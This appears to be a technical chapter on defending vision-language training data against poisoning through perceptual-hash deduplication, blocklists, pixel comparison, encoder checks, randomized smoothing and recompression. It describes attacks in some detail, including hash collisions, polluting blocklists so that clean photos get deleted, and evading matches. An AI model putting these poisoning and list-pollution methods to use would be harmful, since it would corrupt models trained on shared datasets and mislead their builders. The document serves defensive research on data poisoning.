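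The pictures without people produced no collisions, but this doesn't rule out a rate high enough to cause many false matches. Those pictures also form 20.5 billion pairs, and if the true rate were one in seven billion, that many pairs would still contain no collisions about 5% of the time. At that rate, the same dataset and list would produce about 15,000 false matches. ImageNet gives better evidence that the rate for varied pictures is low, because Dwyer's search covered about 50 times as many pairs.

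Deduplication compares every image with every other, so it involves many more comparisons than a blocklist check. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel estimate that in a set of 100 million face photos, about 5.5% would have the same NeuralHash as at least one different-looking photo. They extrapolate from a test of about 200,000 photos by treating NeuralHash as an ideal hash of only 30.7 bits, which would give the collision rate they observed.

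A 2023 European Commission report repeated the widespread claim that PhotoDNA's false-positive rate is no more than one in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced the number to testimony by Hany Farid, PhotoDNA's co-developer, which did not explain how it was measured. At a threshold of 150, they found one false match in about 20 billion pairs of images, which is not far from the claimed rate if that rate refers to pairs. But PhotoDNA's original requirements refer to images, and a program compares each image with every entry on the list. With a million entries, one false match in 20 billion pairs becomes about one wrongly flagged image in 20,000.

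Even at the highest estimate in the table, false matches would remove less than 0.2% of the dataset, so missed copies are a bigger problem for a builder who only deletes matches. However, the wrongly deleted images would mostly be ones that resemble the list's entries. If the list were full of poisoned dashboard photos, the false matches would mostly be clean dashboard photos, which a model needs in order to learn the correct meaning of the warning lights.

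### List pollution

An attacker can also cause false matches by getting a chosen hash onto a list. Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer describe how this could work against a service that detects copies of banned images. The attacker takes an image that the curators would normally ban and alters it slightly so that its hash equals that of a popular harmless picture. The curators see a banned image and add its hash to the list. The service then flags or removes every copy of the harmless picture.

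Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer showed they could make the colliding images, but did not try to get one onto a real list. They suggested keeping the hash function secret, which is hard to do with an open dataset, or using a conventional hash together with a neural one.

Hooda and colleagues simulated a larger attack of this kind. In their scenario, phones check their owners' photos against a list of illegal images and send any matches to a company or government agency. The attacker, a government agency or an insider at the company, wants to see the photos people take at a particular place.

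The attacker collects many pictures of the place and computes their hashes. A clustering program selects a few thousand of these hashes so that as many future photos as possible will have a hash close to at least one of them. The attacker then takes illegal images and alters each one until its hash is close to a selected hash. The curators recognise the images as illegal and add their hashes to the blocklist.

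The researchers used pictures of animals in place of illegal images. Their list had 100,000 entries, and the attacker added 5,000 more. They changed each pixel value by at most 8/255, the same limit as for the low-fuel poison. They tested photos of four tourist sites from Instagram and frames from videos they filmed in two rooms.

| Outcome | NeuralHash | PDQ |
|---|---|---|
| Photos of the chosen place that matched the list, lowest to highest of six places | 23% to 85% | 18% to 59% |
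| Average for the six places | 45% | 36% |
| Unrelated harmless photos that matched | about 1% | about 1% |
| Moderately edited banned images that matched | about 40% | about 30% |
| The same, with a threshold tight enough to prevent the attack | about 2% | about 15% |

The attack worked best in the two rooms that the researchers could film from every angle beforehand. It weakened when they changed the lighting or moved the furniture. With NeuralHash, the match rate in one test fell from 65% to 22% when a person filled a quarter of the picture, and to zero when the person filled more than about a third.

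These results depend on loose thresholds. Two PDQ hashes counted as a match if they differed in up to about 83 of 256 bits, whereas PDQ's developers consider a match confident only if 30 or fewer bits differ. A dataset builder who used the looser threshold on 100 million images would delete about a million unrelated ones. The builder might still be reluctant to tighten it, because the list would then miss more edited copies of the listed images, as the last two rows of the table show.

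If a dataset builder used a polluted list, the program would delete the matching photos instead of exposing them. An attacker could choose hashes that match many photos of check-engine lights, to remove the examples that contradict the poisoned low-fuel photos. Nobody appears to have tested this on training data. Photos of one dashboard symbol in thousands of cars probably vary more than photos of a single room, so the attacker would need more hashes or would remove a smaller share of the photos.

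### Polluting a list of poisons

A perceptual list of known poisons is even easier to pollute, because the attacker doesn't have to construct a collision. They can download a popular clean photo of a check-engine light, poison it, and report the result to the curators. The curators test the image, correctly conclude that it is poisoned, and add its pHash to the list. Every builder who uses the list then deletes the clean photo and all its copies.

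Getting a popular picture onto a blocklist does more damage than planting near-duplicates of it in a crawl. Deduplication usually keeps one image from each group, so the picture survives in some form. A blocklist removes the whole group from every dataset whose builder uses the list.

Requiring several organisations to approve each entry, as Apple planned for its list of abuse images, would make it harder for one dishonest organisation to add a harmless picture. But it would not stop this attack, because every honest organisation would agree that the reported image is poisoned.

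A more useful precaution is to search a large collection of ordinary images before adding a perceptual hash. If the hash matches popular pictures, the curators can publish the poison's SHA-256 hash instead. The list would then miss re-saved copies of that poison but would not block the clean photo. Curators also need a way to correct mistakes. Hooda and colleagues note that the systems they studied had no procedure for requesting a hash's deletion, so a polluted entry could keep removing pictures indefinitely.

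## What further checks add after a match

After a program matches two images, the dataset builder has both files and usually some record of where each came from. Most deduplication programs then immediately delete one of the files. A builder could run further checks first, but different checks solve different problems, and one that prevents false matches may not help against poisoned images.

| Check | What goes in | What it decides | Problem it addresses |
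|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel comparison | Both matched images | Whether the difference looks like compression or an optimised pattern | A poisoned copy among harmless ones |
| Second hash | Both matched images | Whether they really show the same picture | Accidental and constructed collisions |
| Vision encoder | Both matched images | Whether a model would read them alike | A poisoned copy among harmless ones |
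| Source-based keep rule | Dates and origins of the copies | Which copy stays | Deleting the clean original |
| Robust matching | Both images, compared many times or with a specially trained hash | Whether they match despite deliberate small changes | Evasion |
| Recompression | Every retained image | Nothing; it alters the images | Poisons that no check has found |

### Subtracting one image from the other

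The most direct check is to align the two pictures, subtract one from the other pixel by pixel and examine the difference. The difference is compression error if the match is a re-saved copy of the low-fuel photo, and the attacker's perturbation if it is the poisoned copy. Someone with only the poisoned photo could not isolate that perturbation.

A histogram of the pixel differences should have two peaks for the poisoned photo and one for the re-saved photo. Most compression errors are close to zero, and large ones are rare. The poisoning program that Xu and colleagues used moves each pixel value by 0.2 levels per step, so a value that keeps moving in one direction reaches the 8-level limit after 40 of the 2,000 steps. Many differences should therefore end up near +8 or −8.

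*When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025) reports two peaks in the differences between clean pictures and versions poisoned to stop an image generator from learning what they show. Across the 50 pictures tested, JPEG compression at quality 25 turned the two peaks into a single bell-shaped one, like random errors. A check for two peaks could therefore miss a poisoned photo that a website had compressed heavily, although such compression might also weaken the poison.

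A more specific test is to try to recreate the copy from the supposed original. A JPEG file stores the rounding steps its encoder used, so a program can compress the supposed original with the same steps and compare the result with the copy. If the copy is a simple re-save, the two should match almost exactly. The test is much harder if a website has also resized the picture or saved it several times, because whoever runs the test must guess what the website did.

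Resizing also makes alignment difficult. Where the bright symbol meets the dark dashboard, the brightness might change by 100 levels from one pixel to the next. If one copy has shifted by half a pixel, subtraction leaves a difference of about 50 levels along that edge, six times the poison's limit.

Subtraction can show that one of the two pictures carries an optimised pattern, but not which one. For that, the builder has to examine each picture separately. Researchers who study attacks on finished models have developed methods for this, because they normally have no original to compare with. They subtract a cleaned-up version of an image from the image itself and train a classifier on what remains:

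- *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) applies a cosine transform to the difference and trains the classifier to label images as clean or altered.
- Arvinte, Tewfik and Vishwanath (2020), in *Detecting Patch Adversarial Attacks with Image Residuals*, used a denoising program to produce the cleaned-up version. Their method also made attacks harder for people who knew exactly how it worked, but they tested only changes confined to a small patch of the picture.
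- *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples* (2023) uses a JPEG-compressed version as the stand-in for the original. Its aim is to identify which attack altered the image.

No published study appears to have tested pixel comparison on matched pairs from a training dataset. Even an imperfect test could be useful. If a dataset had 10,000 harmless copies and 10 poisoned ones, a test that flagged every poisoned copy and 1% of the harmless ones would flag 110 copies. One in 11 of those would be poisoned, compared with about one in a thousand before the test. The dataset's builder could delete all 110.

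The program needs both files, whereas deduplication needs only their hashes. At ten milliseconds per pair, the program would take about 75 hours on one processor core to compare the roughly 27 million images that MONET's deduplication removed with the copies it kept. Storing the files or downloading them again would probably cost more than the processor time.

### A second hash or encoder

To reduce false matches, a dataset builder can require a second method to match an image before deleting it. Mendez and colleagues required a second match for Institutional Books, and Apple planned to require one on its servers. Suppose each method wrongly matches one unrelated pair in ten million. In a set of 100 million images, one method alone would produce about 500 million false pairs. If the two methods erred independently, only about 50 false pairs would pass both.

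In practice the errors overlap, because some pictures, such as MONET's two quotation cards, are hard for both methods.

Requiring agreement also misses more real copies. When Mendez and colleagues tested 376 images to choose their method, SSCD found 82% of the duplicates and the best version of pHash found 65%. A program that required both to agree would have found between 47% and 65%.

A second method also helps against constructed collisions if the attacker has not prepared for it. When Roboflow's Brad Dwyer ran the two images from the first NeuralHash collision through CLIP, the closest common English words included "dog" for the real photo of a dog and "generated" and "computed" for the artificial picture.

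These checks don't help with the poisoned low-fuel photo. It shows the same picture as its clean original, so two copy detectors that match the two photos are both correct.

Comparing the two images' features in a vision encoder would be more informative. A harmless re-saved copy should have nearly the same features as the original, while a poisoned copy should have features closer to those of a check-engine light. A pair with almost identical hashes but very different features is therefore suspicious, and the attacker cannot remove that difference without weakening the attack. The builder needs the clean original and an encoder similar enough to the one the attacker targeted. This comparison, too, seems to be untested on matched pairs.

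Filters that have no original image to compare against have had mixed results. Jian and Yang tested three that look for images whose features are unusual compared with those of their neighbours, and all three did poorly at telling poisoned examples from clean ones.

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, did better by comparing images and texts together. One of their six measures takes the $k$ images most similar to image $i$ and checks whether their captions resemble its caption:

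$$S(i)=\frac1k\sum_{j\in N(i)} e(y_i)\cdot e(y_j).$$

Here $N(i)$ is the set of similar images, $y_i$ is the caption of image $i$, and $e$ turns a caption into a unit vector. The researchers used $k=10$. The images most similar to the poisoned low-fuel photo should include check-engine photos. Their captions differ from the poisoned photo's caption, so the poisoned photo's score should be low.

On a dataset attacked with Xu and colleagues' method, TraceGuard removed every poisoned pair and 7.39% of the clean pairs. A filter based on how well each caption fits its image removed 5.18% of the clean pairs and none of the poisoned ones. The poisoned photos evidently still fitted their truthful captions well enough to pass.

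Li and colleagues also report serious limits. Their program removed 5% to 10% of the examples from datasets without any poison, or 20% when the data came from mixed sources. For one other attack, it missed the poisons at all four poisoning rates tested below 5%, and rates on the web could be far lower. When attackers who knew the method reworded the texts in a third attack, the program found only 12.67% of the poisons, and the attack's success rate after filtering rose from 1.55% to 16.49%.

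### Keeping the copy with the better source

The older file in a matching pair is more likely to be the clean original, but the rules described for choosing which copy to keep in MONET and Institutional Books did not depend on where a copy came from.

A rule based on age needs dates that an attacker can't control. A website's owner can change the date on a page, and anyone can edit the date stored in a photo. Records kept by other people are better evidence. Earlier crawls and web archives may show what an address served on a particular day, and a published list of SHA-256 hashes shows that a file existed by the time its hash was listed. If a 2023 list contains the hash of one copy and the other copy first appears in 2026, the first is the safer choice. The list also proves that nobody made the first copy to target an encoder released after 2023.

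If a check uses dates to choose which matching image to keep, it must use the date of the file, not of the web address. In split-view poisoning, the address is old but the poisoned file is new, so a rule that keeps the image from the oldest address would retain the poisoned file and delete a clean copy from a newer site.

Trusting particular sources avoids some of these problems. For a picture of a warning light, the builder might prefer the carmaker's manual to an unknown blog. But a site's good reputation does not extend to pictures its users upload, and many ordinary photos do not appear on any site the builder has reason to trust.

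Age is also misleading if the attacker took the original photo. They can post the poisoned version first and the clean one later, so a rule that keeps the older file keeps the poisoned one.

Suppose a source-based rule keeps the clean file in nine out of ten matched pairs. If a dataset contains 50 poisoned photos and all their originals, and every pair matches, about five poisoned photos would remain, compared with 25 if the program chose at random. If only ten originals are present and 95% of pairs match, about 41 would remain, compared with 45 under random choice. A better keep rule therefore helps much less when most originals are missing.

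### Making the match harder to break

A keep rule can act only on matched pairs, so an attacker may try to prevent a match. Researchers have tried to counter this by changing the image comparison method and training more robust hashes.

DualShield, the defence in *Double Down on Defense*, takes the first approach, mainly through randomized smoothing. It adds random noise to both images, compares them, and repeats this many times with fresh noise. It declares a match if most of the noisy pairs match. A small change that barely pushes one comparison across the match threshold is much less likely to change the majority.

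Smoothing also gives a guarantee. If a share $p$ of the noisy pairs match, no change to one of the images can reverse the majority as long as its total size is below

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and a share $p$ of a bell curve lies below the point $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ standard deviations above its mean. If 97.7% of the pairs match, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 2, so the guarantee covers changes with a total size of up to $2\sigma$. The total size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values.

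The researchers used a $\sigma$ of 0.1, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1, and based the guarantee on 5,000 noisy pairs. Even if all 5,000 match, the test shows with 99.9% confidence only that the true share is at least 99.86%. This limits $R$ to 0.2993, which is the average reported for seven of the eight hashes. The widely applicable radius of about 0.3 therefore depends partly on the number of samples. Ten times as many pairs would raise the limit to about 0.36.

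The low-fuel poison can be far larger than that. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, the largest total change to a colour photo of 336 by 336 pixels is

$$\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{336\times336\times3}\approx 18.3.$$

This uses the same 0-to-1 scale, but DualShield resized every picture to 512 by 512 pixels. At that size, the same budget allows a total change of up to 27.8, which is about 60 to 90 times the guaranteed radius. Spread evenly over a 512-pixel picture, a change of 0.3 is less than a tenth of a level per colour value. Rounding every value to the nearest whole level would alone produce a total change of about 1.

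More noise would extend the guarantee, but covering a change of 18 with the same number of samples would require a $\sigma$ of about 6. Pixel values range only from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so that much noise would completely hide the picture.

The experiments are more encouraging than the guarantee. The researchers let attackers who knew everything about the system make total changes of up to 40, 90 or 180. The table gives the share of attacks that broke a match, averaged over eight neural hashes and all three limits.

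| Defence | Successful evasions |
|---|---|
| None | 98.6% |
| Smoothing alone | 43.8% |
| Smoothing and hardening | 11.8% |

At a limit of 40, which exceeds the low-fuel poison's budget, the full defence let through 0.09% of attacks. At 180 it let through 30.8%, but those attacks damaged the pictures much more.

Hardening, the second part of the defence, alters an image before its owner publishes it so that later copies match more reliably. Someone who collects pictures from the web usually gets them after publication, so they would have to rely on smoothing alone. Hardening can change each colour value by up to 16 levels, twice the poison's limit. With both parts of the defence in place, SSCD missed 23.6% of copies with mild ordinary edits, up from 0.5%, mainly because of crops and rotations.

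Smoothing also takes more computing time. The researchers used 100 noisy pairs for each decision, plus 5,000 for the guarantee. Hashing 100 noisy versions of every image in a set of 100 million would raise SSCD's processing time on one graphics card from about 75 hours to 7,500. A builder could avoid most of this extra time by smoothing only pairs near the match threshold.

The other approach is to train a more robust hash. *DINOHash* describes a hash trained on deliberately altered images. In the DualShield tests, attackers still evaded this hash every time when it had no further protection, although even the strictest limit in those tests allowed them a total change of 40.

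In *CertPHash*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained networks to imitate existing hashes, with a guaranteed limit on how far a small change to the input could move the output. They calculated the limit by passing ranges of values through the network. Their simplest example has three layers that multiply by 2, 3 and 4, with negative results set to zero between layers. An input between −1 and 2 gives a range of −2 to 4 after the first layer, which becomes 0 to 4. The second layer gives 0 to 12 and the third gives 0 to 48, so an attacker who keeps the input within its range can't move the output outside 0 to 48. For a hash, the input ranges cover every permitted pixel change, and training rewards the network for keeping the output close to the original hash.

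Yang and colleagues shrank 10,000 everyday photos to 64 by 64 pixels and used them to test a network that imitated PhotoDNA. They could guarantee that every photo would still match after any change of up to 8/255 per colour value. For a comparable network trained only on example attacks, they could guarantee this for 0.01% of the photos.

This guarantee covers every change the low-fuel poison is allowed to make. If the program shrinks a photo by averaging neighbouring pixels, no average can change by more than the largest change to any one pixel. A poison that changes no pixel by more than 8/255 at full size therefore stays within that limit at 64 by 64 pixels.

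A hash that matched everything would also resist evasion perfectly. In the DualShield tests, the version of CertPHash based on PDQ matched every unrelated pair, and the PhotoDNA version matched about 6%. However, the tests used one threshold for all eight hashes, which may not suit CertPHash. Yang and colleagues report that their network separated copies from other pictures better than PDQ, PhotoDNA or NeuralHash did across 16 ordinary edits. They tested their guarantee against collisions only on small images of handwritten digits, where it held for about 95%.

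A more robust hash makes it harder for an attacker to keep a poisoned copy from matching its clean original. This helps if the original is in the dataset and the keep rule selects it. But if the hash guarantees that every image within 8/255 of the original will match it, any poisoned copy within that distance will match too. A perceptual allowlist containing the original would then always accept the poisoned copy, and a perceptual blocklist containing the poisoned copy would always remove the original.

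### Recompressing the images that remain

A builder can also weaken poisons without finding them, by compressing every retained image before training. This works even if the clean original is missing.

JPEG rounds the amount of each wave pattern in a block to a multiple of a fixed step. At quality 50, the standard steps for brightness range from 10 for some broad patterns to 121 for some fine ones. Random changes of 8 levels per pixel shift each amount by about 8. If an amount starts at zero, a step of 100 rounds the shifted amount back to zero, but a step of 10 rounds it to 10. At quality 75, the steps are about half as large, so more of the poison remains.

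Tests have given conflicting results on how well this works. In *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) poisoned 1% of the training images in CIFAR-10, changing each pixel value by up to 16 levels, to make a classifier misidentify one particular car in photos taken from new angles. They then tried three ways of cleaning all the training images.

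| Treatment | Attack success | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.13% | 91.99% |
| Gaussian blur | 90.02% | 91.92% |
| Fewer brightness levels per colour | 2.48% | 89.28% |
| JPEG compression | 0.07% | 83.60% |

JPEG compression almost eliminated the attack but doubled the classifier's error rate, from about 8% to 16%. Using fewer brightness levels was nearly as effective and lowered accuracy much less.

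Xu and colleagues got a very different result with vision-language models. Their attack remained effective in three of four tasks after they compressed every training image. Accounting for compression when making the poisons improved the success rate in most cases. Randomly resizing and cropping the images during training did not stop the attack in any of the four tasks.

Image size may explain part of the gap. A CIFAR-10 picture contains only 16 JPEG blocks, compared with 1,764 in a photo of 336 by 336 pixels, so heavy rounding removes much of what the classifier needs along with the poison. The attacks also differ, because Chen and colleagues had to influence how a whole classifier learned, while Xu and colleagues only had to shift the features from a fixed encoder. Chen and colleagues' result is therefore a poor guide to how JPEG would affect the low-fuel poison.

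Newer tests also show that compression gives partial protection against poisoning at best. Jian and Yang found that it made their attack on vision-language models less successful in some settings but not in others. *DP^2-VL* (2026) studies poison that people add to their own photos to keep models trained on those photos from learning to identify them. In one test, models trained on compressed versions identified people 16.5% of the time at JPEG quality 75 and 24.4% at quality 50. Stronger compression removed more of the poison's effect, but much of it survived.

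Poisoners can also spread their changes across broad and fine patterns, so that the rounding in JPEG compression removes only some of them. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) does this with images designed to teach a model as little as possible. These images withstood JPEG better than earlier images of this kind, and an initial test suggested that they also affect the training of CLIP.

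A builder who also plans to compare matched images should do so before recompressing them, because compression can erase the two-peaked pattern that distinguishes a poisoned image from a harmless copy.
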